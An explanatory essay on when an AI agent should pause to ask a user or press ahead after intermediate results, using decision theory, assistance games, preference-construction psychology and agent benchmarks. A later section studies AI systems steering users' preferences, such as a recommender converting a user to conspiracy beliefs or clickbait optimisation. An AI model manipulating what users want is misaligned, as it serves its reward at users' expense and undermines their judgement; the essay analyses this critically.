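# Pausing or Pressing Ahead When a User's Goals Depend on Intermediate Results

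## How an intermediate result can change what the user wants

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone in a series of steps, choosing each step partly based on the results of earlier ones. People now give agents tasks that take hours, such as researching a market, planning a trip or repairing software. The agent produces intermediate results, which are anything it finds or makes before the final outcome. Some of these would change what the user wants from the rest of the task. When the agent reaches one, it can pause, by showing the result or asking a question and waiting for a reply, or it can press ahead on its best guess of what the user wants. Researchers in decision theory, robotics and interface design have worked on versions of this choice since at least the 1990s.

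Suppose a manager at a subscription business tells an agent, "Find out why subscriptions fell last quarter, then build the campaign that wins customers back." The analysis might trace the fall to price or poor customer support. It might also turn up a data error, in which case subscriptions may not have fallen at all. The example assumes that if the manager does not want the planned campaign, they want exactly one other piece of work instead. The figures below are also assumptions.

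| What the analysis finds | Probability of this finding | Probability that the user still wants the campaign | Probability that the user wants the other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Poor support | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error in the data | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

| What the agent does | Worth to the user |
|---|---|
| The right work | 10 |
| The wrong work | 2 |
| Asks a question | −1, on top of either figure above |

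The manager asked for two jobs in order but didn't say whether the second depends on the result of the first. The manager wrote "the campaign" before anyone knew why customers were leaving, presumably with a cause in mind, most likely price. If price is the reason, a discount campaign is more or less what the manager asked for, and the remaining 5% is the chance that the manager would rather change the price list. If support is the reason, following the order to "build the campaign" may not achieve its purpose, a campaign that "wins customers back", because it would send people back to the support desk they left in anger. If the cause is a data error, there may be nobody to win back. The manager might still want the campaign, perhaps because a rival has started advertising, so the table has 0.3 in that row and not zero.

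Reading the sentence more closely will not help. To give an instruction for every possible finding, the manager would have had to foresee the findings, and they ordered the analysis because they could not. Their wish about the second half of the task is a contingent preference, meaning that it depends on the result of an earlier step.

### Beliefs, utilities and a state the agent cannot see

In decision theory, an agent's belief is a set of probabilities over the things it is unsure of, here the cause of the fall and the manager's wish. Three causes and two wishes make six combinations. For example, "price, and wants the campaign" has probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and "data error, and wants the campaign" has 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The three combinations in which the manager wants the campaign add up to 0.685, so before the analysis the odds are better than two to one in favor of the literal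 plan. If the analysis then finds a data error, four of the six combinations drop out, leaving 0.06 for the campaign and 0.14 for the other work. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.3 and 0.7. The odds are now more than two to one against the plan, although the manager has said nothing new.

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how such numbers can be derived. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If a sure trip to Bangkok seems to them exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. That weighted sum is the lottery's expected utility, and under the orthodox theory people should prefer the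 option with the highest expected utility. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the 10 and the 2 in the subscription example mean nothing by themselves. The important fact is that asking a question lowers utility by an eighth of the difference between right and wrong work. If *p* is the agent's current probability that the manager wants the campaign, building it has an expected utility of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and doing the other work has 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*).

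Using belief and utility to plan over several steps requires a model in which actions can reveal information. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI. A POMDP consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. It also includes the possible observations and the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to. The agent never sees the state itself, so it keeps a belief over states, updates that belief after every observation, and uses it to choose actions. It needs no other record of its history, because a properly computed belief already contains all the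 information that history provides about the current state.

In the subscription task, the hidden state consists of the cause and the wish. Running the analysis reveals the cause, and asking the manager reveals the wish if the manager knows it and answers clearly. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of both. For example, stopping to ask a question delays a robot, and driving into a wall shows it where the wall is. The agent can therefore compare a pause with every other action by expected reward, without a special rule. The benefit of pausing is the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before.

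### Serving a goal one cannot observe

An assistant has to maximise someone else's utility without being able to look it up, unlike the agent in an ordinary POMDP, which can consult its reward function. Three lines of work model this problem mathematically.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), analyzed a single decision, whether a program should act, ask the user or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. The expected utility of opening the calendar is *p* times its worth to a user who wants it, plus (1 − *p*) times its worth to a user who does not. The formula for doing nothing has the same form. Plotted against *p*, each option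 is a straight line, and the two lines cross at a threshold above which the program should act. Asking the user adds a third line. This line is usually above the line for acting at low *p*, because a question bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted window does, and below it at high *p*, because a user who wants the calendar would rather have it without being asked.

In an invented example, opening the calendar is worth 1 to a user who wants it and 0 to one who does not. Silence is worth 0.4 and 0.7 to them respectively, and a question is worth 0.9 and 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar opened, the program does best to stay silent when *p* is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.83, and act when it is above 0.83. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window is more disruptive then, and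 falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more from getting no help.

Horvitz added a way to measure the value of asking a question on the same scale as acting or not acting, but the rule covers one decision about one goal. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should Users Check?* that such rules do not extend to long tasks, where steps depend on one another and losses accumulate. The subscription case supports their objection. Once the agent has the finding, it could apply Horvitz's thresholds directly. Before the analysis, though, a one-time comparison would miss the option of waiting for the finding and asking then.

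*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats assistance as a sequence of decisions. In its hidden-goal decision process, a person starts with a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the world and every action the person takes, and has to infer the goal from those actions. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even when the effect of every action is certain, so in practice no known method solves large cases exactly. But where help never does harm, a short-sighted policy's loss compared with an assistant that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of how uncertain the goal was at the start.

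Fern and colleagues hold the goal constant throughout a task. Their model can still cover the subscription case, where the work the manager wants changes with the finding, because reward depends on the state of the world as well as on the goal. A "goal" can therefore be a fixed rule, such as running the campaign if the cause is price and repairing the support desk if it is support. This works only if the user already has such a rule.

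Assistance games, the current form of the idea, treat the person as a second player rather than as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which human and robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. Both players therefore gain when the human teaches the robot about θ. In the paper's example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that takes two paperclips to mean the human strongly prefers paperclips will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each and the robot correctly infers that the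 human values them almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on the first two items, and the robot's output is worth 3.2 more. A manager makes the same kind of trade by taking a minute to answer an agent's question.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a single POMDP, in which the robot needs to track only the visible state and its belief about θ. It took researchers much longer to solve one at scale. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, each a different house to build in the game Minecraft. With a simulated partner who could see the plan, their assistant cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the finished share of the house from about 71% to 80%. It also learned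 from corrections. When the human broke a block off a wall that was too tall, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall. However, the choice of house was fixed before building began.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extended the game to agents that work through language. The reward is the value of the final outcome, given the user's hidden intent, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, answering them and receiving the wrong help. The reward in the subscription example, with its values of 10, 2 and 1, has the same form.

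### What if the user does not know either?

Most of this theory assumes that the human fully knows θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps that assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference change from round to round, but the human still sees each new one before acting. But a manager who has never considered that the data might be wrong may have no view on what should happen if it is. Having no view is not irrational. Decision theorists usually assume that a person can rank any two options, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgments people actually have and does not require them to have a judgment about everything.

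Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In their model, a person repeatedly suggests one of several options with unknown payoffs, a robot decides which one to take, and only the person sees the payoff. If the person knows the best option and only occasionally suggests a different one, the robot can safely take whatever they have suggested most often. But if the person is still learning and always suggests what has looked best so far, the same robot can, in some cases, leave them both permanently stuck on an inferior option. A robot whose model allows for learning starts by exposing the person to options they might not have tried. The parallel with the subscription task is loose, since the manager chooses once rather than over hundreds of rounds. Still, a request is weaker evidence of what someone wants when they are still finding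 that out.

Whether the user already holds a wish also affects when a question can work. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark that models shopping and travel planning with an agent as a POMDP, includes wishes that no direct question can reveal, because the user forms them only on seeing certain information. The 0.7 in the data-error row could describe a wish the manager already holds or one they have yet to form. The agent's expected utility after the finding is the same in both cases, but asking before the analysis could reveal only a wish that already exists.

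### Missing facts and mistakes

Uncertainty about the facts can look much like uncertainty about what the user wants. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor of an office building. It might read a sign or ask a passer-by for directions, but the passer-by's answer would be about the building, not about their own wishes. One way to distinguish the two cases is to imagine that the agent had perfect information about the world outside the user's head. The robot would then know where it was. In the subscription task, even if the analysis established the data error beyond any doubt, the agent would still have only a 0.3 probability that the manager wants the campaign. More queries to the sales database will not change that probability, but evidence about the manager might, whether from an old memo or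 a direct question.

Mistakes by the agent can be confused with contingent preferences, because both call for the user to check the work partway through. Zhou and colleagues study checks for mistakes, as when an agent clicks the wrong button, the error spreads through later steps, and the user has to find it, correct it and have the work redone. What the user wants stays the same throughout, and the check would be unnecessary if the agent made no mistakes. The subscription agent, by contrast, may have done everything right and still have reason to stop, since the error in the data is in the company's records rather than in the agent's analysis. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, likewise lists what the agent should achieve and which preferences it should respect separately from how the user can verify its behaviour.

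Checking an agent's work for errors can also show users a gap in their own instructions. Zhou and colleagues had eight people supervise agents and check the work only at the end. One participant who was looking for the agent's errors found such a gap, complaining that the results were far from what they had intended and that if the agent had stopped earlier, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were."

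## Changed facts, unstated wishes and wishes formed on seeing a result

Users do not always have clear intentions to explain, although the participant who wished the agent had stopped earlier assumed they already had them. In the subscription example, the manager could drop the planned campaign for any of five reasons. A question at the start of the task would reveal some of these, but others appear only once the agent has a finding to report.

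### Five reasons to change course

The simplest reason is a change in the facts. Suppose the manager's goal throughout is to win back as many subscribers as possible on a fixed budget. If customers left over the price, a discount campaign will work best. If they left over poor support, hiring support staff will. Asking the manager at the start cannot settle which is best, because the manager does not know why customers left either. Once the analysis has found the cause, the agent can press ahead, provided that it knows the goal and the manager has left the choice of method to it.

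Knowing the end is hard because people often state a means as if it were the end. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) gives the example of a student who wants unfurnished housing. If a search tool asks whether they want a room, a studio or an apartment, the student may answer "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The tool then favors apartments over an unfurnished studio near the university that would have suited the student better. The manager's request to "build the campaign" may also state a means.

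An unstated preference is a wish the user already holds but has not mentioned. For example, the manager may refuse on principle to give discounts above 20%. The agent could learn this by asking one question at the start. It could also ask after the analysis, but by then it may have drafted a campaign around a 40% discount.

The manager may also have already decided how to respond to a possible finding. For example, they may want to hold the campaign back until the support desk has improved if support turns out to be the cause. They could have included this in the original order, and the agent can learn of it early by asking about that specific condition, as in "What should I do if the cause is support?" But before the analysis, the agent would have to ask about every possible cause, and all but one of the answers would go unused, whereas afterwards it needs to ask only about the cause it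 found.

A wish can also turn out to be impossible. Suppose the manager wants the campaign to go out by text message, and the agent discovers midway that the company has deleted its former customers' phone numbers. If the agent had asked early on, it would have learned that the manager wanted text messages, but not that the numbers were gone. It could also have asked for a fallback in advance, making this an if-then wish, but only if it had some reason to expect the problem. Once it knows that the numbers are gone, it can ask whether the manager would prefer email or post.

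Finally, the manager may form a new wish, or triggered preference, on seeing a result. Suppose the analysis shows that a third of the lost subscribers were students who canceled in June. The manager has never thought of students as a separate group but, on seeing the figure, wants a cheap summer plan for them. The agent cannot discover this preference by asking "Is there anything else you would like?", so it has to pass on the figure. It can do this in a question, such as "A third of those who left were students. Would you like a plan for them?", because the information only has to reach the manager.

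| Reason for changing course | Question before the finding | Question after the finding | Showing the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end, changed facts | Cannot settle it | Unnecessary if the agent knows the end | Unnecessary, though the user may want to check it |
| Unstated preference | Settles it | Settles it, perhaps after wasted work | Unnecessary |
| If-then wish | Settles it if the question names the condition | Settles it | Lets the user apply the rule |
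| Unachievable preference | Reveals the first choice, and the fallback only if the user has one ready | Settles it if the agent says what is impossible | Prompts the user to choose a fallback |
| Triggered preference | Cannot settle it | Settles it only if the question contains the information | Settles it, sometimes only with an explanation |

The agent cannot observe which row applies, and the rows overlap. A manager who is asked "What if the data are wrong?" may not have considered the possibility before, in which case the question helps to form the wish.

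### If-then wishes when the fact is missing

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on if-then wishes. In its tasks, the rule is somewhere on record, but the agent lacks the fact that decides whether it applies. The subscription agent differs in that it has the finding but doesn't know the manager's rule.

The benchmark has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences among them. The agent must infer these from scattered records of past conversations, orders and searches, many of them irrelevant, and then order deliveries, arrange visits to local businesses or book travel. In tasks that depend on an if-then wish, it must find the wish, notice that it does not know whether the condition holds, and ask the user or look it up. Claude models averaged 46.0 out of 100 on ordinary personalized tasks and 27.4 on the if-then tasks. DeepSeek models averaged 44.1 and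 27.8, and GLM models 36.4 and 19.3.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often carry on without recognizing that they know too little. That probably explains part of the drop in scores on the if-then tasks. But these tasks require everything the ordinary tasks do, plus a further step, so scores would fall somewhat even if agents were good at spotting missing facts. Agents also struggled to use preferences they were given. The Claude and DeepSeek models scored only 51.2 and 52.7 even when the experimenters told them the user's true preferences.

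### Scores by kind of wish

*AcCoRD* (August 2026) scores agents separately on unstated, unachievable and triggered preferences. It divides unstated preferences into hard ones, which the user insists on, and soft ones, where the user will accept something else and be partly satisfied.

The 100 shopping scenarios take place in a simulated store with more than a million products. In the 100 travel scenarios, the agent makes two to four bookings, choosing each from about 14 options. A shopping scenario contains about five wishes on average and a travel scenario about eleven. In one shopping scenario, a shopper who recently switched to a plant-based diet wants protein powder for at most $45. It must be dairy-free and gluten-free. The shopper would like it to be free of genetically modified ingredients, but would still be four-tenths satisfied on that point if it weren't. They want strawberry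 flavor, which the store cannot supply, and will settle for vanilla. They also want a pack of 19 servings, but this wish comes up only if the agent mentions that size.

A language model, GPT-5.1, plays the user and follows a different rule for each kind of wish:

- **Hard unstated preference:** the simulated user reveals it only in answer to a direct question, and does not volunteer several at once.
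- **Soft unstated preference:** the simulated user mentions being flexible only after the agent reports difficulty.
- **Unachievable preference:** the simulated user withholds the fallback until the agent says that the first choice is unavailable.
- **Triggered preference:** the simulated user reveals it only when the agent names the exact feature or presents an option that has it, and deflects general questions.

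The experimenters tested five models, one from 2024 and four from 2025, so the results describe agents well behind those available in December 2026. The scores below, from 0 to 1, show how far the final purchase or booking met each kind of wish in runs that the agent completed. Each cell gives the shopping score first, then the travel score.

| Model | Hard unstated | Soft unstated | Unachievable | Triggered |
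|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.15 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| Average | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.52 |

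Every agent met all of a user's wishes in fewer than 30% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 26% in shopping and 21% in travel, or 29% in shopping with a prompt described below. These rates are low partly because there were many wishes to meet. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of eleven wishes would meet all eleven only 31% of the time.

*AcCoRD* reports that triggered preferences are the hardest kind for every model in both domains. The scores support this for shopping, where the average is 0.17 for triggered preferences and 0.70 for unachievable ones. But in travel the two kinds are about equally hard, and three of the five models did slightly worse on unachievable preferences.

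The design of the travel scenarios may explain the tie. Each booking has one correct option. It is the only option that meets the fallback for an unachievable preference, and it meets the triggered preference while its three closest rivals do not. Both scores therefore depend heavily on how often the agent books the correct option, and the agent can sometimes identify that option from the user's other wishes without learning of the triggered one. An agent is much less likely to find the right product by this kind of luck in a store with a million products.

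The shopping result has weaknesses too. The scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences, and some are odd, such as a user discovering on reading a label that they want exactly 19 servings. The simulated user also failed to reveal about a quarter of the triggered preferences it should have, which lowers the scores for reasons unrelated to the agent. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.17 and 0.70, but its exact size means little.

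The high scores for unstated preferences should also be read with caution. A soft preference earns partial credit even when the agent misses it, so 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.71 on hard unstated preferences in shopping even though it sent the user no messages in at least half of its completed runs, so it met many of these preferences without asking about them.

The experimenters also tried a prompt that required the agent to declare, before each step, whether it was uncertain about any relevant preference. If it was, it had to write to the user, and if not, it had to act. Llama and DeepSeek, the two weakest models in shopping, became stuck in conversation. Llama finished 96% of its travel tasks without this prompt and 23% with it, and DeepSeek fell from 100% to 57%. For the other three models, the overall score rose in five of six comparisons and fell in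 one, and no change exceeded 0.03.

Claude's travel results are the most informative here, because Claude did ask more. Its average number of messages rose from 4.5 to 7.5 per task, yet its score stayed at 0.61 on unachievable preferences and at about 0.65 on triggered preferences. The result for triggered preferences is expected under the simulated user's rules, because the user deflects general questions however often the agent asks them.

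### Wishes that take shape in the asking

A simulated shopper whose instructions mention 19 servings from the start, with a rule about when to reveal that wish, doesn't form the wish along the way. Psychologists have questioned whether many of real people's wishes exist in a definite form before someone asks about them.

People often construct their preferences while answering a question, and two ways of asking that ought to be equivalent can produce opposite answers. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments that show this. They contradict the traditional assumption that people have reasonably well-defined values and that careful questions bring them out. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, first published in 1980) describes that assumption, under which methods of asking are "neutral tools".

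The best-known experiment took place in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers compared two bets. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers had to choose, they split about equally. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the one with the large prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the other one higher. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, whereas people making a choice pay more attention to the odds.

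Economists raised the stakes, controlled for income and ran the experiments themselves in case people behaved differently with psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Two teams eliminated them in markets where people made the same trades repeatedly, saw the results and lost heavily when their choices were inconsistent.

Few people who give an agent a task are in such a market. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Deciding what to do about a data error in the subscription figures is probably such a choice. So the form of a question can matter even when the agent asks at the right time. A manager choosing between a student plan and a better support desk might pick one, then assign more money to the other.

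These experiments show that an unfamiliar question partly shapes the answer people give, so an agent should rely on that answer less than on a fact about the user's diet. They do not show that people have no real wishes. Someone with lactose intolerance wants dairy-free powder however the agent asks.

### Examples in place of questions

If people work out what they want by looking at what is available, an assistant could show them options and let them react. In this method, called example-critiquing, a tool shows a few options, the user objects to something about them ("too far from the university"), and the tool adds the objection to its model of the user's preferences and searches again.

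With this method, someone looking for a cheap laptop with long battery life may see only machines that weigh about three kilograms and never think to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore added suggestions, which are options that do not best fit the wishes stated so far but probably would if the user had one more.

In one example, a student has asked only for low rent. The cheapest option is a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, 17 minutes from the university. An unfurnished studio five minutes away costs 600 francs, and two rooms are cheaper. To estimate whether the studio is worth showing, the method assumes a 0.5 chance that the student cares about each other attribute. If the student does care, the chance that the attribute puts the studio ahead is 0.5 for type of housing, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture. The chance that none of the three does so is (1 − 0.25)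 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.25), or about 0.51. That leaves a chance of about 0.49 that some unstated wish would make the studio worth having, the highest figure for any option. A larger unfurnished apartment seven minutes away scores zero, because other options already offer everything it could add for less money.

Two studies tested this on students looking for real housing. In the first, 63 people used the tool online. Those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial list, compared with 0.64 for those who saw only the best matches. Both groups went through about three rounds.

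The second study, with 40 students, tested whether the extra preferences led to better choices. Each student used both versions of the tool and then went through all 100 apartments to decide which one they liked best. Of those who started without suggestions, 45% had found their favorite on the first attempt, and the figure rose to 80% after they used the version with suggestions. Of those who started with suggestions, 72% had found it on the first attempt and 67% after using the version without. The advertised improvement of "up to 78%" compares 80% with 45%, so it includes anything the students learned on their first attempt. Comparing only first attempts is fairer and still shows a large difference, 72% against 45%. The students who saw suggestions first also needed fewer rounds.

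An agent reporting an intermediate result could use the same principle, giving priority to the findings most likely to change the plan if the user turns out to care about them. It would then show the student cancellations before a chart confirming what the manager already believed.

### What a question cannot bring out

An example does not always help. A shopper can look at a viscose sweater and a lyocell sweater and still have no idea which fabric they would prefer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, June 2026) presents a model of such users. It starts from the argument of Fischhoff (1991) and Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) that people construct preferences through what they encounter and learn.

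The model, CoPref, uses a three-way distinction from the economics of information. Users can state a preference about search features, such as price and size, as soon as someone asks. For experience features, they first have to see real options. For credence features, such as the choice of fabric, they need an explanation. Among the five cases above, a wish about a search feature is an unstated preference, while wishes about experience and credence features are both triggered preferences, though their triggers differ.

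To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation. People differed in which features they could answer questions about without help, and gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

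These percentages are high estimates because any written answer counted as a preference. Some participants may have written something only because they were asked the same question again, and no comparison group was asked it twice without help. The study also did not check whether people kept to their answers when they saw real sweaters. The finding that people can say when they do not yet know what they want may be more solid. An agent can learn whether a user already has a preference by offering "I'm not sure, show me some" as a possible reply.

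Saracay and colleagues then used the model in a benchmark called CoShop. Each of its 300 simulated users has a target item taken from a real person's history of buying clothes or rating films or books. At first, the user cares about only two to four of that item's features on average. The agent can talk with the user for up to five turns, then searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the features they have come to care about, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

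Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6% of the time with CoPref users. Its success rate fell both because these users don't state every preference at the start and because they can't answer every question. The results for GPT-5.2 separate these two effects. It succeeded 57.0% of the time when a question could draw out any preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. No model exceeded 56% on any of the three catalogs.

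The transcripts suggest why. All five models asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered an explanation of a technical feature, so none brought out a single credence preference. When they showed items, they often repeated features the user had already mentioned. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had clearly said. In one test, replacing the agent's item descriptions with complete ones from the catalog raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%.

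Some of CoShop's users are implausible, however. The benchmark categorizes features by comparing what a person bought with what the catalog contains, and features that are rare in the catalog tend to become credence features. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers. They cannot say whose books they want until the agent explains something, though real readers can. The low scores therefore overstate how often agents would fail with real people, but they are still good evidence that agents rarely explain things unprompted.

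A deeper problem is that the target in CoShop never changes. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compared people who design surveys about values to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. An agent helping CoShop's users is in the archaeologist's position. It may need a better tool than a question to uncover what they want, but nothing it shows them can make them want a different item.

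### Does helping to form a wish also steer it?

Real users do not have this protection. If the manager can't form a wish until the agent shows them something, the agent has to decide what to show. If it had broken down the cancellations by region instead of by occupation, the manager might have asked for a regional campaign and never thought of students. An agent that then delivered a good regional campaign would have satisfied a wish it had largely created.

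In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this worry. In their model, the value of an outcome depends on the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change that state. An agent influences the user if its actions change the probabilities of the different ways the user's state of mind could develop over time, compared with doing nothing.

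In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first showing is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, after which each further showing is worth 100 to him. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is positive by the third showing, so it will convert him, although the original Bob would want it never to show him such material.

One correct reply to the objection is that an agent cannot avoid influencing people. Showing the laptop shopper only heavy machines also steers the shopper, by omission, and a manager who receives a finished campaign will probably judge it differently from one who first saw the figures on students. Pressing ahead is therefore not a neutral alternative to pausing, but the reply does not justify any particular choice of what to show. Telling the manager about the data error and showing Bob conspiracy theories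 both count as influence under the definition, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics alone may not distinguish good influence from bad.

Another reply is that the student plan does no harm if the manager is glad of it, but Bob the believer is glad too. Judging an agent by what users think at the end leaves it free to change what they think, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings comes close to this. Approval counts for more when the user has seen what the agent left out. In the housing study, the students went through all 100 apartments before naming their favorite. Suggestions led more of them to an apartment they still preferred after seeing the whole list.

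The study also shows how hard it is to rule out steering. When shown suggestions, students chose apartments that cost about 7% more (570 francs versus 532). Viappiani and colleagues took this as a sign of satisfaction, reasoning that people pay more only for something they like better. But an agent working for landlords could produce the same increase by pushing expensive apartments. The reason to accept the researchers' interpretation is that their method chose suggestions by how likely they were to match an unstated wish and did not favor higher rents. Users of commercial shopping agents usually cannot check how suggestions are chosen.

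An agent that served only the wishes the user had at the start would gain nothing by changing them. But it would also give no weight to triggered preferences, so the manager would get the original campaign whatever the analysis found. And it could still influence the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent loyal to the original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

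Making the agent short-sighted, so that it cannot plan to change anyone, also fails, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it where a more far-sighted one would not.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found faults in all of them. The most cautious, which they proposed, allows an agent's behavior only if the user, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. Suppose a runner asks for shoes at around $80, and the comparison is with an agent that presses ahead and buys a plain pair. If the agent instead shows a pair with carbon-fiber plates for $140, the runner will want and buy it. The runner originally values the plain pair at 8 and the plated pair at 5, but after seeing the plated pair,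 values them at 4 and 9. The standard forbids showing the plated pair because, by the runner's original wishes, it is worth 3 less than the plain pair. The standard would allow it if the plated pair also cost $80 and the runner had originally valued both pairs at 8.

This rule is sensible for an agent that brings up extras nobody asked about, but it is too strict for all intermediate results, since it could forbid an agent from reporting bad news that leads the user to abandon a plan they liked. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may be the only behavior that passes in many settings, and that people sometimes want to be influenced, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A manager who orders an analysis is also asking to have their mind changed, at least about why subscriptions fell.

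Doctors face a similar difficulty with informed consent. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, as Slovic recounts, argued that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to build those preferences and cannot claim merely to supply information and leave the decision to them. He held that the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for this, but thought it required more conversation than doctors usually have with patients.

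For the subscription agent, this would mean telling the manager why it chose to break down the cancellations by occupation, mentioning that a breakdown by region is available, and keeping the original campaign among the options. These steps take more of the manager's time and would not stop an agent built to sell something, but they would make its influence easier to notice. Researchers could also test for steering directly by repeating the last stage of the housing study with AI agents, showing users everything the agent passed over and counting how many change their minds.

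## What a pause is worth

A question to the manager is worth asking only if the reply is likely to improve the work enough to outweigh the interruption. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this in the 1960s, using the principle that information helps someone make a decision only if it might change what they do. Early treatments include *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, first published in 1961) and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory".

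To value a question, the agent works out the expected utility of the best thing it could do now. It then goes through the possible replies, works out the best thing it could do after each one, and averages those utilities according to how likely each reply is. The difference is the value of information:

*Value of a question = Σ P(reply) × (expected utility of the best action after that reply) − (expected utility of the best action now)*

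The agent should pause if this value exceeds the cost of pausing.

In the subscription example, the right work has a utility of 10 for the manager, the wrong work has a utility of 2, and asking a question subtracts 1. Suppose for now that the manager always answers correctly, so a reply guarantees the right work. If the analysis points to poor support, the agent thinks the manager is equally likely to want the campaign or the other work. Either choice has an expected utility of 6, and a reply would raise this to 10, so the reply is worth 4. The same calculation applies to the other findings.

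| Finding | Probability | Utility of pressing ahead | Value of a perfect reply | Value minus the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Poor support | 0.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Error in the data | 0.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

So the agent should pause if it finds poor support or a data error, and press ahead if it finds that price was the cause. In the price case, one manager in twenty will get a campaign they didn't want. Pressing ahead is still the right choice, because asking all twenty would lose 20 in total and save only 8.

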